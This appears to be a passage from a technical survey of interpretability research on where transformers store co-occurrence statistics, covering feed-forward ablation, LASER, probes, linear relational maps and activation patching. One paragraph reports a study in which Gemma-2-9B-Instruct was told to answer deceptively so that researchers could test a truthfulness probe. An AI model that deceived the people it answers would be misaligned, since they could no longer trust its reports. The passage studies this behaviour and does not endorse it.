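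Suppose the trigger is "q", the answer in this sequence is "m", and $\alpha$ is 0.5. About half of the earlier "q"s come right before "m", and the rest come right before the generic token. In the next sequence the answer may be "k", but the generic token stays the same. So the model can learn the generic token from the corpus but has to find "m" in the prompt.

A two-layer transformer trained this way gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. With the second feed-forward layer removed, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98. Its second attention layer had learned to attend to answers that followed earlier triggers and to avoid generic tokens in the same position. Removing the feed-forward layer therefore deleted the statistic but left this model able to read the prompt.

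The result doesn't hold for every feed-forward layer. When the team removed the first feed-forward layer instead, the model predicted the generic token with high probability, so that layer had been helping the model find the answer. In a variant whose second feed-forward layer was a single matrix, removing either layer helped the model find the answer.

It is also unclear whether the second layer had stored a bigram. The training loss covered only the last position, which always contained the trigger, so training gave the layer no incentive to treat the trigger differently from other characters. Chen and colleagues found that the layer raised the logit of the generic token whichever character they fed it. That looks more like a general bias toward one token than an association between two. The embedding and unembedding matrices were also random and fixed, so the model could not store bigrams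 in the direct path between them, which is where the model with no layers stores them.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the association first

The full model learned to predict the generic token within about five training steps, well before it could find the right answer. To explain this, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one feed-forward matrix. Both contribute to the logits, and all trainable weights start at zero.

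Their first theorem describes the model after one gradient step on $m$ sequences. It concerns the margin $\Delta$, the logit of the generic token minus the highest other logit. Let $N$ be the vocabulary size, $T$ the sequence length, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ the learning rates of the feed-forward matrix and the value matrix. For a fixed probability of failure, the theorem gives approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{ff}}=\eta_f\left[\alpha\pm O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}\right)\right]$$

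$$\Delta_{\text{attn}}=\eta_v\left[\frac{\alpha}{N}\pm O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\ln N}{m}}+\frac{\ln N}{m}\right)\right]$$

In each bracket, the first term is the signal and the rest is the possible error from seeing only $m$ sequences.

The feed-forward signal is $\alpha$ regardless of vocabulary size. This layer takes only the current position as input, and that position always contains the trigger, so every sequence moves the same weights in the same direction. The signal exceeds the error once $m$ is somewhat larger than $\ln N$.

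Attention starts out uniform, so the attention layer averages all the tokens in the sequence. The trigger is a small part of that average, and the averages from two different sequences overlap only by about $1/N$, so the signal shrinks by the same factor. The signal exceeds the last error term only if $m$ is on the order of $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the feed-forward signal is 0.5. The attention signal is about 0.008 with a vocabulary of 65 and 0.00001 with a vocabulary of 50,000. A higher learning rate for attention would not reduce the number of sequences needed, because it would multiply both the signal and the error.

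This explanation differs from Im and colleagues', in which a matrix learns late because the matrices between it and the output must grow first. Im and colleagues averaged over the whole corpus, so their gradients contain no sampling noise. In Chen and colleagues' model, the unembedding matrix is fixed and nonzero, so the value matrix can learn from the first step, but its gradient is noisy. Both effects could occur in a real model.

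A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward matrix predicts the generic token, one step on the query-key matrix, with unlimited data, makes attention favour positions just after a trigger, especially those that contain the answer. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues calculate how attention comes to avoid the generic token. The calculation assumes that this token is rarer than the others, and they note that the result would be reversed if it were more common. This is a serious limitation, because generic words such as "the" are among the most common in real text.

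### Cutting the rank of feed-forward weights

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in models trained on ordinary text, using LASER, a method that Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in *The Truth is in There* (2023). Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components, ordered by size. LASER keeps the largest components of one matrix in one layer and discards the rest, without further training. For each task, Sharma and colleagues used part of the data to find the cut that helped most, then measured its effect on the remaining data.

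The best single cut raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of simple facts about people and places, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Cuts to late feed-forward layers helped most, cuts to early ones hurt, and cuts to attention helped less. Accuracy improved most on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus.

On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had often answered with a word such as "the" or "of". When the team kept only the small components, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type. Sharma and colleagues hypothesise that the large components support the right answer and the small ones interfere with it. If so, a rare co-occurrence can leave a usable trace in the weights even when it doesn't show in the model's answers.

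The benefit varies a lot between models. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on the same facts. LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text from the Pile.

Chen and colleagues applied LASER to Pythia-1B, keeping 1.25% of the rank of the first matrix in the last feed-forward layer. They used the prompt "Madrid is located in".

| Next token | Probability in full model | Probability after LASER |
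|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

This is what we would expect if the layer had been promoting generic words. But "the" is not wrong here. The full model continued with "the north of Spain", and it predicted "Spain" immediately when the prompt ended in "the country of". The model already had the fact, and the cut mainly changed how soon the model produced it.

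LASER also separates the large and small components of a single feed-forward matrix, rather than separating feed-forward layers from attention. If Sharma and colleagues are right that the large components support the correct answer, "Spain", then feed-forward weights help produce both that answer and "the".

The team found a similar effect on 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to pick "Mary" from the prompt. Applying LASER, this time to layer 11, raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

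In saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B, "the" had a high probability from about step 10 in both tasks. The probability of the correct name began to rise after about step 500, and it exceeded those of "the" and the other name after about step 2,000. The prediction "Spain" also appeared later than "the". This matches the order in the artificial task.

Chen and colleagues attribute the model's early prediction of "the" to an association with prepositions, and found "the" near the top of the predictions after 30 different prepositions. However, Chang and Bergen found that models' predictions first approach unigram frequencies during training, and a model at that stage would predict "the" after almost any word. A test that uses only prepositions can't distinguish these explanations.

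The results on harder problems are mixed. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the prompt can include different numbers of worked examples. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after Chen and colleagues applied LASER to one late feed-forward layer in each model.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
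| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

LASER improved all three models with one or two examples and made them worse with four or eight. Apart from Phi-3's ten-point gain with one example, the changes were small. Chen and colleagues suggest that LASER may remove misleading associations, but the drops with four or eight examples suggest that it removes something useful too.

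### Attention can store associations too

Feed-forward layers are not necessary for storing the generic token. When Chen and colleagues trained their two-layer model without any, the association appeared to move into the value matrix of the first attention layer. Keeping 5% of the rank of one of that layer's matrices improved the answers a little, and keeping only 1% ruined them. They also analysed a single matrix that has to learn both the right answers and the generic token. With two possible answers, they proved that the smaller of its two components holds the generic association, so removing that component leaves the right answers. (Im and colleagues' Pythia comparison without feed-forward output also suggests that these layers aren't the only place for such statistics.)

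Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a one-layer transformer can also store facts in either attention or the feed-forward layer. In the attention-only construction, "France" raises the logits of every stored answer about France and "capital" raises the logits of every capital, so only "Paris" gets a boost from both. In the other construction, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to "Paris".

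When the team trained such models on invented facts, accuracy stayed near 100% as they moved parameters from one component to the other, as long as attention kept enough parameters to pick out the subject and the relation. A simplified model with only attention also went through a stage in which its answers did not depend on the subject. At that stage, the attention weights held a corpus statistic, so a model given a question about the capital of France would name capitals in proportion to how often each is the answer to a question about capitals.

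*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares attention and feed-forward layers by freezing one at its random starting values and training the rest of the model. The models had to memorise 262,144 random pairs. Because freezing leaves fewer weights to train, the last column shows the information stored per trainable parameter.

| What stayed frozen | Pairs memorised | Bits per trainable parameter |
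|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.98 |
| Query and key weights | 69% | 2.25 |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 |

Feed-forward layers contributed most to memorisation, but the model also did much worse without trained query and key weights. In a task where the model had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt, freezing the feed-forward layers left accuracy at 100%, while replacing attention with a fixed random pattern that ignored the input reduced it to 11%. So the claim that attention reads the context is better supported than the claim that feed-forward layers store word associations.

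### Co-occurrence falls between the categories

Chen and colleagues define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token. Under this definition, completing "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "Dutch" counts as reasoning from context, because the model has to combine the name with the relation. GPT-J's wrong answer "Google" after "Bell Labs is owned by" also counts as reasoning from context, even though the error follows how often the two names occur together. Evidence that a feed-forward layer promotes "the" after "in" therefore doesn't show where the model stores its association between Bell Labs and Google.

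They note that one could extend the definition to everything in the residual stream at the last token, including information about earlier words that attention has moved there. But then a single prediction could need attention to bring "Bell Labs" to the last position and a feed-forward layer to turn it into "Google". Reading and storing would be two steps in the same prediction, so one could no longer assign it to either component alone.

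### Newer and larger models

Recent theory often still places facts in feed-forward layers. For example, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that such a layer can store any set of facts of a certain form if it is wide enough. The proof does not show that trained models store facts this way.

Experiments on trained models give less uniform results. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They blocked the output of attention or feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were still related to the subject. Blocking early feed-forward layers substantially reduced that number in most GPT models, and blocking early attention layers also did so in most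 Qwen models.

However, a patching test on the same Qwen models pointed to the feed-forward layers. A Llama model with three billion parameters depended on early attention, but one with eight billion did not. A drop in recall after blocking attention is also hard to interpret. In "Bell Labs", attention has to bring information about "Bell" to "Labs" before any layer can recognise the company, so blocking it could prevent recall even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

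Depth may matter as much as the type of component. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) compared activity during factual recall and multi-step reasoning across 28 layers. About 74% of attention heads and a third of feed-forward neurons were more active during one of the tasks. The heads more active during recall clustered in earlier layers, and those more active during reasoning clustered in later ones. These differences in activity don't show which components the answers depend on.

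Interventions also provide evidence about text that a model has memorised word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who switched off attention in the highest layers and found that models reproduced less memorised text while their general performance held up.

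## What can probing show about co-occurrence?

Blocking or trimming a layer shows whether a prediction depends on it, but not what information its vectors contain, which a probe can help identify. The best evidence that a model's internal vectors reflect co-occurrence comes from a method related to probing, in which researchers calculate a linear map from the model instead of training a classifier.

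### How a probe works

To fit a probe, a researcher runs a model on many inputs labelled for some property, records the vector $h$ at one layer for each input, and trains a simple classifier on those vectors, usually a linear one that computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$. The model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs, the vectors at that layer contain information about the property.

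High accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about the word "dog" predicts its random label, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise the label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

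A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one's control score shows that it can memorise much more. Accuracy alone can also mislead when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

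Selectivity isn't a perfect guide either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on a similar control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe, not the vectors.

Memorisation is a particular risk for corpus statistics because a word's frequency, like the random label, is a fixed property of the word. A probe trained on "peanut" could memorise its count. Testing the probe on words that weren't in its training data prevents this, but the probe could still be relying on something correlated with frequency. One remedy is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for vectors taken from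 different points in a model's written reasoning. Position alone predicts part of the result, so one of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position. A comparable control for co-occurrence would shuffle counts only among pairs whose words are about equally common.

### Readable but not used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and examined a probe for true and false statements in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. They listed the 200 features most aligned with the probe and the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists shared only 22 features (11%), though this was well above the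 two or three expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next token lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed no predicted tokens. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed every predicted token but left the average score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the predicted tokens.

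A failed probe doesn't prove that a model ignores a property, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that image models counting objects relied on middle-layer vectors from which a linear probe could barely read the count. None of these experiments involved corpus statistics, but a probe for co-occurrence could likewise find information the model doesn't use or miss information that it does use.

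### A linear map from subject to answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models complete sentences such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the residual stream at "Davis", the last token of the subject, in some middle layer. Let $o$ be the final vector at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". All the computation in between is a complicated function $F$ that turns $s$ into $o$. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one linear map could stand in for $F$ across all the subjects of a relation, such as musicians and their instruments:

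$$F(s)\approx Ws+b$$

They calculated $W$ from the model's Jacobian. This is a table of derivatives whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ tells us how fast the $i$th number in $o$ changes as the $j$th number in $s$ changes. Close to a known subject $s_i$ with Jacobian $J_i$, the function is approximately $F(s_i)+J_i(s-s_i)$. Averaging over $n=8$ examples gives

$$W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i,\qquad b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F(s_i)-J_i s_i\bigr]$$

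In practice, this $W$ underestimates how much $o$ changes. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation and correct for it by multiplying $W$ by a constant greater than one. They don't train the map to give right answers, so it has little opportunity to learn the task on its own, although they do choose the layer for each relation by testing which works best.

Two scores measure how good the map is. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same token. Causality tests the map in reverse. Suppose we want the model to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. We take the final vector $o'$ that the model produces for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and use the map to work out the change in $s$ that should produce it:

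$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

We then add $\Delta s$ to the vector at "Davis" and let the model finish its computation. The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. (Since $W$ is hard to invert reliably, the team used an approximate inverse based on its largest components.)

In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of 47 relations. For company chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, even though the model named 69 of them correctly. A model can evidently give a fact correctly without storing it in a form this method can find. The map also did much worse when applied to the subject's initial embedding, so the early layers must add most of the relevant information to the vector at "Davis".

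The same maps give another example of readable information that doesn't reach the output. The team wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood before asking for the answer. One, for instance, states twice that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J gave the right answer 2% of the time, but the map, applied to the vector at the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

### Counting in the training batches

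In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why some relations have good linear maps and others don't. They attribute the difference to co-occurrence, and tested this with 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, excluding from the analysis one in which 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

The team counted co-occurrences in the batches of text that OLMo processed during training. A batch consists of fixed-length sequences of tokens, and a subject and object co-occur if both appear in the same sequence. The team wrote a tool that searched about two trillion tokens of Dolma for some 10,000 names and terms, which took about a day on 900 processors. The main advantage of counting by batch is that the team could count what the model had seen by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens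 to two trillion. It also avoids counting pairs that appear in the same document but that the model never saw together because the document was longer than a sequence, although the difference turned out to be small. The team had no batches for GPT-J, so they used document counts from the Pile.

Across relations, the causality score correlated more strongly with average subject–object co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a model that gives the same answer to everything, as early checkpoints often do, is easy to imitate. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives the same warning about faithfulness.

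Average causality exceeded 0.9 above a co-occurrence count of about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps at that point. This matters because counts and model quality both rise during training, so a correlation between them could have reflected only how long the model had trained.

These thresholds apply to averages over all the pairs in a relation. They don't imply that OLMo-7B learns a particular fact on its thousandth exposure, and some relations had good maps below the threshold. Three models are also too few to conclude that larger models need fewer examples.

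Linear maps and correct answers usually occur together, but not always. OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions about stars' constellations correctly after seeing five examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. For eight common-sense relations, such as fruits and their colours, the correlation between causality and co-occurrence fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues point out that co-occurrence is a poorer measure for these relations because a text can explain what a historian does without using the dataset's exact phrase.

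A later study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the study used a different score, a different model and document counts. But it does cast doubt on the idea that co-occurrence is always the best predictor.

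Their best predictor uses no counts. They calculated a Jacobian for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. This measure had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a linear map works when the model readily associates the subject with the answer, whatever the question. Frequent co-occurrence could be one cause of that association, which would explain why counts only partly predict faithfulness.

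They also found faults in the scoring, which compares only the first token of each answer. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university it had to name, so a map could match the model's output without distinguishing one university from another. Two relations with years as answers initially scored a perfect 1.000 because the model and the map were both predicting a blank space.

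### Estimating a count from the model

Merullo and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurs in the training text. Its inputs were the faithfulness and causality scores and the model's probability and accuracy for the right answer. They tested it on relations it had not been trained on.

For objects, such as "The Beatles" as the answer to a question about John Lennon, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 8. Without the scores from the linear maps, the error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67. The most useful input was a strict version of causality, in which an edit counts only if it makes the new answer the model's top prediction.

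Co-occurrence counts were harder to estimate. Using the linear maps reduced the average error from 2.3 to 1.9, but always guessing the average count did almost as well. So although co-occurrence predicts which relations have good maps, the maps are little help in estimating how often any one pair occurred.

The method transferred to a model trained on a different corpus. When trained on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J, it put 65% of object estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 42% when using only probabilities and accuracy. When trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates for GPT-J varied widely.

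| Subject | Object | Estimated count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The last two rows are estimates of the same number, but they differ by a factor of 44 because the team measured the map with a different son for each. The method may give a rough idea of what a closed corpus contains, but only from many measurements.

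### From a table of counts to a circle

Co-occurrence can also determine how the vectors of related words are arranged. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives this shape from how often the months appear near one another.

The derivation is for word vectors of the word2vec kind, which factorise a co-occurrence matrix. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The matrix is

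$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that Levy and Goldberg found in word2vec, so each entry of $M$ measures how strongly two words are associated. The method splits $M$ into patterns called eigenvectors, each with a weight called an eigenvalue. A word's coordinates are its values in the patterns with the largest weights, each multiplied by the square root of that pattern's weight.

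The key assumption is that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January is related to March as June is to August. Seasons make a smaller example. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

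Each row is the one above it, shifted by one place. The heaviest pattern, with weight 2.2, has the same value for every season and so doesn't distinguish them. The next two patterns each have weight 0.8. One contrasts winter with summer, and the other spring with autumn. Together they place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63).

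Any matrix with this shifting structure splits into sine and cosine waves. With twelve months, the slowest pair of waves completes one cycle a year and produces the circle. Faster waves have smaller weights and add ripples to it. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. If the association between places depends on distance, their vectors form something like a map. The predicted shapes match those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models.

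The theory also explains why linear probes can read years and geographical coordinates from these vectors. The sum of a few waves closely approximates a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more waves. Pairwise counts could be enough for a date probe to succeed, so its success doesn't prove that the model has a special mechanism for constructing a timeline.

### From a table of counts to a tree

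*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same reasoning to categories. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. On average, words closer together in the hierarchy co-occur more, and the association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

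Suppose the matrix entry for two words depends only on that distance, and the hierarchy is a regular tree that splits in two at each level. Swapping the two branches below any word then leaves the matrix unchanged. Nava and Wyart proved that the matrix therefore has only two types of pattern. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree, and others contrast the two branches below a single word. Among the leading contrasts, those between larger branches have greater weight, so broad distinctions come before fine ones. In a tree of organisms, the heaviest pattern is nearly constant, the next separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

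They compared this prediction with word2vec vectors and with the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, sampling up to 5,000 small trees for each starting word. Both sets matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The co-occurrence model also reproduced a pattern that other researchers had explained by its usefulness: the difference between a category's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector.

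The evidence from Gemma covers only these unembedding vectors, not the layers before them. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several meanings, which a language model can distinguish by context but a single word vector cannot.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If the circle of months comes from co-occurrence, one might expect it to disappear when the months no longer co-occur. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* reports a test of this. The experimenters took a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, deleted the information about how often months appear with one another, and computed new word vectors of length 1,000. The circle survived, with the months in the right order. (They left "May" out of the plot, since it is also a common verb.)

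How often the months co-occur with other words can reveal their order. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Mathematically, the weights of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months' co-occurrences with each other fill only 144 entries however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, deleting those entries therefore hardly affects the patterns with the largest weights.

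Vectors with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words have to keep the patterns that many words share and drop details about individual word pairs, including the deletions.

The vectors for "December" and "January" are therefore close because of how both words co-occur with hundreds of other words, not because of how often they appear together. An experimenter who deleted every sentence containing both might see no change and wrongly conclude that co-occurrence was irrelevant. The test used word vectors computed from a matrix, so we don't yet know how far the result holds for a language model trained on altered text. It may also apply less to arbitrary facts, such as who owns Bell Labs, because far fewer words carry information about them than about the time of year.

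### What the causality score adds

These correlations don't show how co-occurrence in the training data affects the model's output. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions about how exposure shapes the vectors, because that would require training models on altered data. Pairs that often appear together also tend to involve well-known people and places, which could help the model in other ways.

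The causality score does provide causal evidence about a later part of the route. The edit changes only one vector, at one token and one layer. If the answer changes from "trumpet" to "guitar", the model must be using information at that place, which a probe alone cannot show. Hernandez and colleagues also checked that the edit wasn't just inserting the answer directly. It worked better than inserting the unembedding vector for "guitar" at the subject's position, and often as well as inserting the guitarist's own vector.

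The map doesn't show how information travels from the subject's vector to the output. $W$ summarises the combined effect of all the attention heads and feed-forward layers in between, and quite different combinations of these components could produce the same $W$. If the relation between companies and their owners had a high causality score, we could conclude that GPT-J reads the owner from the vector at "Labs". We still wouldn't know which weights added the information about Google to that vector, which heads carried it to "by", or whether the model learned the association from documents that mention both companies.

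## What can activation patching show about memorised associations?

Activation patching tests, one at a time, the components that a linear map from subject to answer skips over.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should continue with "Paris", and saves its internal vectors. The contrasting run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the contrasting prompt, but the experimenter replaces the vector at one place, such as the output of one feed-forward layer at the last token of the subject, with the vector saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that place as usual.

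If the output moves towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which applies patching to corrupted text, excludes every pair whose lengths differ.

Zhang and Nanda measure the effect with the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and scale it so that 0 means no change from the contrasting run and 1 means full recovery:

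$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{contrasting}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{contrasting}}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Eiffel Tower) | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Contrasting (Colosseum) | 9 | 14 | −5 | 0 |
| Patched at component A | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Patched at component B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

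For component A, recovery is (1 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.6. Component B scores nearly as high, but patching it only lowered the "Rome" logit and left the "Paris" logit unchanged. The patch may simply have damaged the model's recall of the Colosseum, which is a reason to check the two logits separately.

Experimenters usually repeat the patched run for many layers, positions and heads. Which components they can find depends on the prompts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Patching between "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. If both prompts name the Colosseum but the correct completion is its city in one and its country in the other, patching finds components that select which fact to recall.

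Activation patching doesn't detect a component that does the same thing in both runs. For example, it wouldn't detect a feed-forward layer that promotes "the" after "in" whatever the landmark, even if that layer held a strong bigram statistic.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching can also go in the other direction, inserting vectors from the contrasting run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show why the direction matters. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next feed-forward layer raises the logit for "Prize" when its input contains both words. The contrasting prompt consists of random words.

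Inserting the head's clean output into the contrasting run does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but inserting the neuron's clean output does. In the clean run, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding is enough to break the prediction. Restoring a component therefore tests whether it is sufficient, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components could produce the prediction alone, restoring either one would recover the prediction, but corrupting only one would not break it.

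Patching in a late-layer neuron's output from the clean run can restore that run's answer because the output already reflects the computation in earlier layers. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the association is stored in that layer.

### Stored in the weights or read from the prompt

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" doesn't contain "Paris", so the model must get the link between the tower and Paris from its weights. The source of the model's answer is harder to identify when the prompt contains a possible answer, for example when it states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland.

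An experimenter can vary the two sources separately. Replacing "London" with "Madrid" changes what the model could copy but not the stored answer, "Warsaw". Replacing "Poland" with "Kenya" throughout changes the stored answer to "Nairobi" but leaves "London" available to copy. A component that matters only in the first comparison handles information from the prompt, while one that matters only in the second handles the stored association.

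Even a copying task can involve stored associations. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name given in the prompt. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the final position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model answered with a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". The prompt didn't contain "George", so the model must have drawn on what it learned in training.

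### Causal tracing and attention knockout

Two earlier experiments shaped the usual picture of how models recall facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that needs only one prompt. The contrasting run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts.

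Restoring one vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject and that later attention layers copy the result to the last position in the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the second half of this route with attention knockout. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over several adjacent layers by setting the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the right answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35–45%,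 and did so at earlier layers. (Since attention weights must add up to one, the blocked weight moves to other tokens. He, Liu and colleagues avoid this side effect by setting weights to zero after the softmax.)

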